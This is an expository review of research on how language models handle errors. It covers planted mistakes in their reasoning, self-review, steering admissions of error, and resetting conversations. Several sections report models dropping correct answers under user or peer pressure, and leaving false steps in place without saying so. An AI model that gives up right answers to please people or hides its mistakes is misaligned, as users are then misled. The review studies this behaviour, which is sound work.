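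In one problem, a worker's overtime rate is 1.2 times her normal $10 an hour, but the altered solution used 1.5 times. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that overtime therefore paid $15 an hour, then stated that the rate in the problem was 1.2 times and corrected the figure to $12. Silver and colleagues found explicit corrections like this one even in models without special training in reasoning. They also found implicit corrections, which didn't mention a mistake.

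The table shows how often each model reached the right answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the last column, a different model wrote the beginning of each solution.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
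| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recovered almost completely from the planted errors. QwQ, also a reasoning model, did much worse when it continued another model's text. Silver and colleagues report that QwQ began its usual self-checking only when the opening was in a familiar style.

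Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at how models reach the right answer after such an error. They took problems that a model had solved, changed one step of its working, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three groups. In a self-correction, the model points out the mistake and fixes it. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. In what they call a silent bypass, it reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

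| Model | Task | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
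| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B | MMLU | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard consists of difficult reasoning tasks. When a model silently bypasses an error, the error doesn't affect the final answer, but the false step stays in the text, where a reader, or the model in a later turn, may rely on it. A search for phrases like "wait, that's wrong" would miss nearly all of Gemma-2-9B's recoveries on GSM8K.

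The boundary between a silent bypass and a self-correction is blurry. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify the continuations, and the share of recoveries classified as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded its instructions. Two human annotators agreed on every case of error propagation in a sample of 500. They also judged that the automatic classification overcounted self-corrections and, on BIG-Bench Hard, propagated errors as well.

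Models followed the altered step more often on questions that were harder for them. Within MMLU, where the format and types of alteration were the same across subjects, Gemma-2-9B's error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Changing a number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems.

The results of Silver and colleagues don't fit this pattern neatly. Relative to their normal accuracy, their models recovered more often on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than on the easier GSM8K. Their GSM8K results also differ from Jia and Mu's. Gemma 2 27B recovered in about one case in eight in their study, while the smaller Gemma-2-9B recovered in more than nine out of ten in Jia and Mu's. Differences in the planted errors may explain much of this. Jia and Mu changed a number or an operation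 by rule. Silver and colleagues had a model write the errors, and it could also change the meaning of a phrase, such as turning "60% of $5" into "60% more than $5". Silver and colleagues also always placed the error in the first 100 tokens, and in Jia and Mu's data, early errors did more damage than late ones. The recovery rate in either study therefore depends on the planted error as well as the model.

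### Why reasoning models resist errors in some tests and not in others

Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning removed the effect of past errors, while Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning models remained vulnerable. Both groups tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, so a difference between the models cannot explain the conflicting results. Results for the DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B also varied. It followed an altered step in at most 17% of cases on each of Jia and Mu's tasks, but its accuracy in the Game of 24 fell from 40.7% to 15.6% when it saw a wrong draft.

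The experiments differ in whose text contains the error, but this does not seem to matter much. Sinha and colleagues put the wrong totals in the model's own earlier turns, and Cheng and colleagues put the wrong draft in the user's message. The HMMT drafts came from GPT-OSS-120B and the two Nemotron models, which lost 9 to 15 points. The Qwen3 models read only drafts by other models and lost 8 and 13 points. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, six of the seven models recovered about equally often from errors in their own text and in another model's.

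A more promising explanation is that the model could ignore the wrong totals but not the wrong draft. Each total was just a number, and the user's messages still contained everything needed to calculate the right one. A draft contains a whole argument, and the prompt instructed the model to work through it. GPT-OSS-20B improved when the researchers dropped that instruction, which supports this explanation, but Nemotron-32B's results on GPQA are evidence against it.

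The difficulty of the task probably also contributes. A Qwen3 model that reasons first can add numbers reliably, so it has little need to rely on its earlier answers. On a contest problem that it solves only half the time, a plausible draft may look better than any answer it finds itself. This fits Jia and Mu's results and the small losses of the commercial models. But high accuracy without a draft did not always protect a model. Qwen3-8B solved 76% of the Game of 24 puzzles on its own and 33% when given a wrong draft.

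Cheng and colleagues also chose problems on which strong open models were inconsistent. This makes the effect look larger than it would be on a whole benchmark, though it cannot have created the gap, since the models faced the same problems with and without a draft. Qwen3-32B lost 30 points on the 569 problems they selected from MMLU-Redux. If wrong drafts had no effect on the remaining problems, the loss across all 2,629 would be about 6.5 points. However, a model is most likely to have a failed attempt in its context when working on problems it sometimes gets wrong.

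Some of the loss might come from the added text rather than the error. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra text in the context made two reasoning models reason more briefly and check their work less often. Sinha and colleagues controlled for length with their error-free histories, but Cheng and colleagues compared prompts with a draft to prompts without one. Correct drafts raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy, so added text is not always harmful, but those drafts also supplied the answer. An unrelated solution of the same length would be a better control. To separate the other explanations, researchers could give Qwen3-32B the same contest problem after a wrong answer alone and after a full wrong solution, and vary whether the prompt asks the model to check the earlier work.

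## Experiments that ask a model to find and admit its own error

Cheng and colleagues tested reasoning models with a failed draft in their context and, in some versions, a label marking it as wrong. In a harder test, a model gets only its own answer and a request to look at it again.

### Reviewing an answer without new information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called this intrinsic self-correction. They tested it by having the model answer a question, write a review of its answer, and then answer again with the review in its context. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

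| Model | GSM8K: first answer | One review | Two reviews | CommonSenseQA: first answer | One review | Two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

No model scored higher after reviewing its answers. All but GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per set, so a drop of a point or two could be chance. The drops for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA and for Llama-2 on both sets are far too large to be chance. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

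Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the answer key to stop the model's revisions as soon as its answer was right. Under that rule, a review can never change a right answer to a wrong one, and even random guessing would improve a multiple-choice score. GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7% with the answer key. In another case, the review prompt described the task better than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description in the original prompt, reviewing lowered the score from 81.8% to 75.1%.

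Whether a review helps depends on two rates, which Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, call harmful and beneficial revision. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of right answers that the model changes to wrong ones, and b the share of wrong answers that it changes to right ones. Then

accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)b

and the review helps only if (1 − a)b is greater than ah. A model that starts at 50% needs b to be larger than h. A model that starts at 95% needs it to be more than 19 times larger, because it has so few errors to repair and so many right answers to lose.

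### What has changed since 2023

Developers have since trained models to review their work. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model over several attempts at the same problem. Reasoning models now check their work as they write. In the experiment by Silver and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most errors inserted into its own reasoning.

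The request that failed in 2023 also works better now on at least some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without giving them feedback. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must find true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by substitution. The other two tasks in the table are the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions whose answers changed from wrong to right, then the percentage whose answers changed from right to wrong.

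| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro Preview; 2.5 Pro on the last task) | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On SAT, the models corrected many errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100%. Across BBEH subtasks, the average gain also tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65, with language models rating each subtask's verifiability). This fits the 2023 diagnosis, since a model that can check its answer no longer has to rely on an impression of whether it was right.

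Review appeared to improve results on Humanity's Last Exam, but most of the changes cancelled out. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11.0% of the questions right at first, then overturned 8.5 of those 11 percentage points on review. Four of the five models gave up more than half of their right answers. Their first scores were so low that many of these answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case the review was mostly a second guess. Stav and colleagues also compared a reviewed answer with a single unreviewed one, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had shown why this matters by testing a "debate" in which copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised one another's answers. With nine responses per question, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

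Stronger models may gain less from reviewing their own answers partly because their remaining errors are harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a 2026 paper by Li that divides self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting an error. In Li's paper, weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

### The same error in the user's text and in the model's

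A model that fails to correct its own error may be unable to, or it may be able to but never start. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by placing the same error, such as "The answer is 3" after the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?", either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, with everything else unchanged. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it has the knowledge it needs.

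Tsui measures the gap with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's reply) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that a model corrects an error as often in its own reply as in the user's message, and 100% means that it never corrects the error in its own reply but sometimes does in the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. On school mathematics, it reached the right answer in 97.4% of cases when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own reply.

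Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. The table shows average accuracy for the 14 open models on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school problems with an inserted error, and 448 harder problems in which a language model had made a genuine mistake.

| Condition | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
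| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

DeepSeek-V3's average over the three sets rose from 0.567 to 0.902, almost the same as the 0.908 of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base. Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off, rose from 0.117 to 0.868. One word contains no information about arithmetic, so these models must already have been able to correct the errors but lacked something to start the correction.

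Tsui traces this blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to write and reward polished answers. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples generated by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Nearly all of these examples were about subjects other than mathematics, yet the model's accuracy on school mathematics after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The model seems to have learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics.

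The 64.5% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real mistakes that a model could have fixed, for two reasons. First, a planted error is usually one the model would not have made. Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made themselves, and moved them into the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They had therefore failed to use knowledge they had in at least that share of cases, but they may have been unable to fix most of their real errors at all. Second, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so a model that abandoned whatever it had just written would also do well. The same word might overturn right answers, as the reviews did on Humanity's Last Exam.

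Moving the error from the reply to the user's message changes both its apparent author and its position in the conversation, as Tsui acknowledges. The blind spot therefore does not show that models favour their own work. When Silver and colleagues changed only the author, most models recovered about equally often either way, so position seems to matter more than authorship. A model partway through a reply tends to continue it, whereas a new reply to a user is a natural place to disagree.

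### Probing and steering an admission

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied errors that the models had made themselves and had the knowledge to recognise. They asked questions that are easy to get wrong, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model where Clinton was born and what her profession was. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it. Then they put the question and the wrong answer back in the context and let the model continue from the end of that answer, without asking it to check anything.

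Yang and Jia count it as a retraction if the model then says that its answer does not fit the question. This only requires the model to acknowledge the error, but even that was rare. On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers, Olmo2-7B 13.2%, Qwen2.5-7B 11.2% and the larger Llama-3.1-70B 53.0%. On questions about celebrities' parents, the rates for the three smaller models were 14.8%, 1.5% and 2.9%. The rates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 46.1% with "Can you name…" and 5.8% with a version ending in "Just name one".

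To find out what distinguished the answers that models took back, Yang and Jia used probes. At every token and in every layer, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + c)

Here w is the list of weights, c is a constant and σ is the function that maps any number into that range. The researchers chose the weights so that the score separated right answers from wrong ones in 2,400 general-knowledge examples. They then applied the probe to the models' own answers to the birthplace and celebrity questions.

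The probe was poor at identifying which of these answers were right, but much better at predicting which ones the model would retract. The model was likely to retract answers with low scores. Yang and Jia interpret the score as the model's momentary belief in its answer, which can conflict with the model's response to a direct question. Ordinary measures of uncertainty, such as how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words, predicted retractions barely better than chance.

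A prediction like this could still be a coincidence of sorts. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. Steering is the equivalent of pushing the needle. Yang and Jia averaged the hidden states after right answers and after wrong ones, took the difference v, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model processed the last token of a new answer:

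h′ = h ± αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Since everything else in the context stays the same, any change in what the model writes next must come from the change to h.

Pushing the hidden state toward "wrong" made all three small models take back more than 70% of their answers, and pushing it toward "right" reduced retractions almost to zero, so this feature of the hidden state influences retraction. The push toward "wrong" did not make the models better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. Llama-3.1-8B took back 92.7% of its wrong answers to the birthplace questions, but about half of all the answers it took back were correct.

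Steering worked partly by making the model keep writing. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B stopped right after the name in 74% of cases, which left no room for an admission. Steering toward "wrong" cut this to 0.2%. Adding the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 25.8% to 57.4%, though it did not help on the celebrity questions. This resembles the effect of "Wait", except that "is" does not hint at a problem.

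The rest came mostly from the content that attention passes from the answer to later tokens. With "is" in place, Yang and Jia copied parts of the attention calculation from a steered run into an unsteered one. Copying the attention values raised the share to 97.8%, about the same as full steering. Copying the attention weights from the heads that steering affected most raised it only to 59.4%. A model may therefore attend to its answer as much as it needs to without getting any information that marks the answer as wrong.

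Steering becomes more useful with a separate probe that flags wrong answers. When Yang and Jia steered Llama-3.1-8B only on the flagged answers, it retracted 74% of its errors, and 81% of its retractions were justified. Ordinary training on labelled examples gave similar results: the model retracted 85% of its errors, and 78% of its retractions were justified. After this training, the original probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately, so the training had changed the model's internal assessment as well as its phrasing.

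The experiment doesn't require calling that assessment a belief, because the same results would follow if v represented something narrower, such as whether the next sentence should endorse the answer. Tsui's steering experiments also suggest that there is more than one way to trigger a correction. Tsui found a direction that separates errors in the model's reply from errors in the user's message. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along this direction raised its accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while steering it by the same amount in a random direction had almost no effect. Adding "Wait" also produced many corrections, but it barely moved the model along the direction Tsui found.

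### Saying "you are wrong" and supplying the answer

In most conversations, the user prompts the model to reconsider by objecting. An objection can include both a claim that the answer is wrong and a better answer. Tran (2026) separated the two in *Not One Belief*. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. Tran then sent different second messages after the same first answers.

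| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the model is wrong and gives a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

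The bare objection did far more harm than good. It repaired 15% of the errors and destroyed 60% of the right answers, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. Supplying the right answer repaired most errors, with or without an accusation. (Most of the right answers lost in those two rows come from the automatic scoring, which had trouble with alternative names.)

Tran next looked at the 81 errors that remained after the model was asked to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn repaired two. Giving the model the option to abstain repaired none. The model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly. Asking only the original question in a new chat also repaired none. Telling the model the right answer, in various phrasings, repaired 75% to 95%.

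The fresh chat's failure is less surprising than it sounds. Tran set the model to always choose the most likely next token, so the same question should produce nearly the same answer. More importantly, the model got these questions wrong with an empty history, so its clean baseline was wrong and there was no influence from earlier context to remove. A fresh chat can only undo an error that came from the conversation. Starting again would help if the traveller's false claim about Sundays had misled the chatbot, but not if the chatbot had learned the wrong timetable in training.

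Tran fixed the method and a threshold for success in advance, then repeated the main tests on more questions and on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Asking again, giving the model the option to abstain, or starting a fresh chat repaired at most 5% of persistent errors in any of these models. None of the tests asked the models to reason step by step, so a reasoning model might repair more.

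### Repairing an answer or copying it

When a model changes its answer to match the user's, it may have recognised the right answer, or it may have adopted whatever it was given. The messages that supplied a wrong answer act as a control. If Qwen2.5-7B had been checking the user's suggestions against its own knowledge, it should have accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. But when the user simply stated an answer, the model accepted the right one on 57 of the 81 questions it had got wrong (70%), and gave up its own right answer on 77 of the other 119 (65%) when the user stated a wrong one. Lack of knowledge cannot explain those 77 changes, because the model had answered the same questions correctly moments earlier.

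Other results suggest that the models do more than copy the user's answer. When the message also said that the model was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 80% of the right answers but replaced only 25% of its own right answers with wrong ones. The same pair of messages moved Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, to the right answer on 50 questions and away from it on only 8. These models must distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones at least some of the time. Tran also supplied the right answer under a different name. Qwen2.5-7B still repaired 77% of the persistent errors, and it repeated the user's exact wording in only about half of those repairs.

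A stronger test would ask about something that follows from the corrected fact. Supplying the answer might correct the model's replies to direct questions but leave its replies to indirect ones wrong, as some of the cache repairs by Mao and colleagues did. A model that has only copied a name could leave everything else it derived from its first answer unchanged.

Tran also replaced the user's answer with a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. Four models corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors when the sentence contained the right answer, and 2% to 12% when it did not. Sentences without the right answer also lowered accuracy on questions that the models had answered correctly, from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

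*AhaPro* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can fail after noticing a conflict. It may not come up with a better answer, or it may come up with one but not adopt it. Tran's models readily adopted an answer once they had one, so they seem to have failed in the first way. In the planted-error experiments, by contrast, the model could usually produce the right answer. This may explain why a single word was enough in those experiments, while a plain "that's wrong" achieved so little with Tran's models.

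### When several others disagree

Models that work in teams read one another's answers, so the same problem arises without a user. Qu et al. tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the model saw the answers of six invented colleagues, without any reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three colleagues chose the right option and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

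Harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9% when all six colleagues gave the same wrong answer, while beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5% when all six gave the right answer. Qu et al. conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

The size of this difference depends on the comparison. The researchers point out that the two rates come from different questions. A model can lose a right answer only on questions it was able to answer, and can gain one only on questions it got wrong, which are probably harder. The baseline also favoured the right option, which had three votes while no wrong option had more than one, so beneficial revision started from a higher rate and had less room to rise. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, followed unanimous colleagues to the wrong answer in 95.5% of cases and to the right one in 98.2%, so it was no easier to mislead than to correct. But its baseline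 rates were 4.1% and 55.6%, so the increase was larger for wrong answers and still appears to support the conclusion.

Prompts that encouraged reflection did not help the model tell good revisions from bad ones. Step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revision only when all the colleagues were wrong, and asking the model to reconsider at the end made it less willing to change its answer in general.

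### Entrenchment during reasoning

Counting revisions requires an answer key. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a test that works without one, based on a property of rational belief. Suppose that someone thinks a proposal has a 70% chance of passing and is about to think it over. If she already expects to end up at 80%, she has a reason to say 80% now. A rational reasoner may change her mind a great deal, but she cannot predict in which direction. Formally, if b is her belief before reasoning and Δb is the change that follows, then for every starting value p

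E[Δb | b = p] = 0

This is called the martingale property. To test it, He and colleagues collected many questions and fitted a straight line that predicts the change from the starting belief:

Δb = β₁b + β₀ + ε

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and ε is the part of the change that the line does not predict. The property requires a score of zero. A positive score means that beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the reasoning reinforces its starting position. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% gains on average 5 percentage points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 30%.

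Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, reasoned about future events, opinions posted on a debating forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated how strongly each passage supported the claim in question. When the models reasoned on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instructions.

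Random errors in estimating the starting belief cannot explain these positive scores. If the estimate is too high by chance, the later change will look too low, which lowers the slope. But a model can also score above zero without keeping an error, if it starts too cautiously at 60% and then finds good reasons to move to 80%.

He and colleagues therefore checked whether forecasts were worse when the Martingale Score was further from zero. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Forecasts were slightly better than this baseline when the Martingale Score was near zero and worse when it was around 0.04. They did not find the same relationship for the paper decisions, perhaps because acceptance is a noisy measure of a paper's merit.

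## Experiments that compare verbal correction with removing the text

Starting a fresh chat did not help the models in Tran's study, because their errors had not come from the conversation. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) planted errors in the conversation and compared ways of retracting them verbally with ways of removing them from the context.

### Eight corrections for the same false claim

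Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 multiple-choice questions each from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects. A program picked one wrong option per question in advance, and the user argued for it over three messages, saying first that it "might be" the answer, then that they were "pretty sure" of it, and finally that it was "definitely" correct. The model replied to each message with an answer letter. In the tests that kept this history, the user then suggested that the model maybe ignore the earlier preference, and the actual correction came next.

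Shnaidman recorded the probability the model gave each letter instead of sampling a final reply. The figures for residual influence below are based on the probability of the user's wrong option.

A model counted as restored on a question set only if its averages met five conditions. Residual influence had to lie between −0.025 and 0.025. Accuracy could be at most 1 percentage point below the clean baseline, and the probability of the right answer could be at most 0.025 below it. The other two conditions limited how much less decisive the model could become. With seven models and two question sets, there were 14 pairs.

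| Correction | What the model reads | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reset | The whole history, then a request to ignore the user's preference completely | 2 |
| User retraction | The whole history, then "I was wrong earlier" and a request to ignore the claim | 2 |
| System reset | The whole history, plus a system instruction warning that the user may have pushed a wrong answer | 2 |
| Self-verification | The whole history, then an instruction to check the options internally | 3 |
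| Neutral summary | A note that some options came up and that no user claim counts as verified, then the question | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | The question and options, with a note that the user's claims are excluded | 12 |
| Truncation | A request to reset, then the question | 14 |
| Full removal | The question alone | 14 |

### What a failed reset looks like

The counts don't show how far each correction fell short. For the ordinary reset, Shnaidman also published the average probability of the user's wrong option at each stage.

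| Model | TruthfulQA: clean | After pressure | After reset | Residual influence | MMLU-Pro: clean | After pressure | After reset | Residual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 0.897 | 0.665 | 0.499 | 0.091 | 0.925 | 0.726 | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.096 | 0.926 | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.081 | 0.971 | 0.343 | 0.262 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.076 | 0.933 | 0.113 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.957 | 0.356 | 0.272 |
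| Mistral-7B | 0.105 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.091 | 0.915 | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.126 | 0.852 | 0.068 | −0.058 | 0.085 | 0.972 | 0.267 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.146 | 0.862 | 0.628 | 0.481 | 0.099 | 0.887 | 0.833 | 0.734 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.087 | 0.239 | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.078 | 0.675 | 0.352 | 0.274 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the pressure raised the probability of the wrong option from 0.081 to 0.971, an increase of 0.890. The reset lowered it by 0.628, about 71% of that increase, leaving a residual influence of 0.343 − 0.081 = 0.262. The model got 42.4% of the questions right with no history, and it got 38.7% of those wrong after the pressure and the reset.

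The same model's result on TruthfulQA shows how strict the test is. The reset removed about 99% of the effect, but this pair counts as a failure because accuracy ended at 66.6%, compared with 70.0% at baseline. So "2 of 14" means that verbal correction rarely restored the baseline fully, though it may still have helped in the other 12 pairs.

After the reset on TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong option a lower average probability than if the user had never mentioned it, as though the request to ignore the claim were evidence against it. This may explain a small inconsistency in the count for the ordinary reset. The count is two, but by the published averages only Gemma-2-9B on TruthfulQA seems to meet the stated conditions. The second pair could be Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA if the rule did not exclude negative gaps. Whether the count is one or two hardly affects the contrast with removal.

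### Removing part of the pressure

Shnaidman also deleted the pressure one step at a time in five pairs where the reset had left a large gap, and kept the final request to reset the same.

| What stayed in the context | Mean residual influence |
|---|---|
| All three messages of pressure | 0.462 |
| The weak and medium messages | 0.408 |
| The weak message only | 0.278 |
| None of the pressure | 0.001 |

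Deleting the more insistent messages and keeping only the mild "I think the answer might be…" still left 60% of the original residual influence on the models. But the experiment always deleted later messages first, so it can't show whether the mild message mattered because it came first or whether any single mention would have had the same effect.

### Length, repetition, mention and labels

The number of turns in the conversation does not explain the gap. When Shnaidman replaced the pressure with neutral messages and kept the number of turns the same, residual influence was −0.007, compared with an average of 0.303 over the 14 pairs after real pressure.

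In another control, the user insisted on the right answer. After the reset, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.755 and the usual wrong option 0.053. Shnaidman concludes that repeated confidence is not enough to cause harm. But these models get only about half of the questions right with no history, so the user's claims seem to have kept their influence here too, this time toward the right answer. The control rules out general confusion from being pushed, but it is weaker evidence against repetition as a cause.

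Shnaidman also tested whether it was enough to mention the wrong option once before the reset.

| Earlier text about the wrong option | Residual influence |
|---|---|
| None | −0.002 |
| A previous user's claim, quoted with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 0.046 |
| A statement that the option is unsupported or incorrect | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention it | 0.165 |
| Three messages of pressure | 0.303 |

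Pressure had the largest effect, but a single neutral remark had more than half that effect, so merely mentioning the option seems to account for much of the gap. Even a statement that the option was wrong made it more likely. Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff made a similar argument about denials in people. A retraction that repeats the false claim may also make that claim more likely.

The models had also been replying with a letter, so they might have kept repeating that letter. Shnaidman tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B by shuffling the answers' letters after the reset. On TruthfulQA, the model chose the old letter 22.8% of the time, close to chance (22.4%), and chose the user's wrong answer under its new letter 54.8% of the time. The pull therefore followed the content. Without the shuffle, the model chose the user's wrong answer 73.0% of the time, so changing the layout weakened the pull somewhat.

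Even in the third of cases where the models found the wrong option least plausible at baseline, its average probability rose from 0.0001 to 0.230 after the pressure and the reset.

### How much the comparison proves

Full removal had to match the baseline because its prompt is identical to the clean prompt and the scoring involves no random sampling. Shnaidman calls it an upper bound rather than a practical remedy. Truncation adds only a request to reset, and its success shows that this request does no damage by itself.

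The neutral summary and the factual reconstruction are more informative because their wording differs from the clean prompt. But Shnaidman wrote both as fixed templates that never indicate which option the user favoured. No model had to read the conversation and decide what to leave out, which is the hard part of removing an error by summarising. The few failures may only reflect sensitivity to wording, since a drop of more than five correct answers in 500 counted as a failure.

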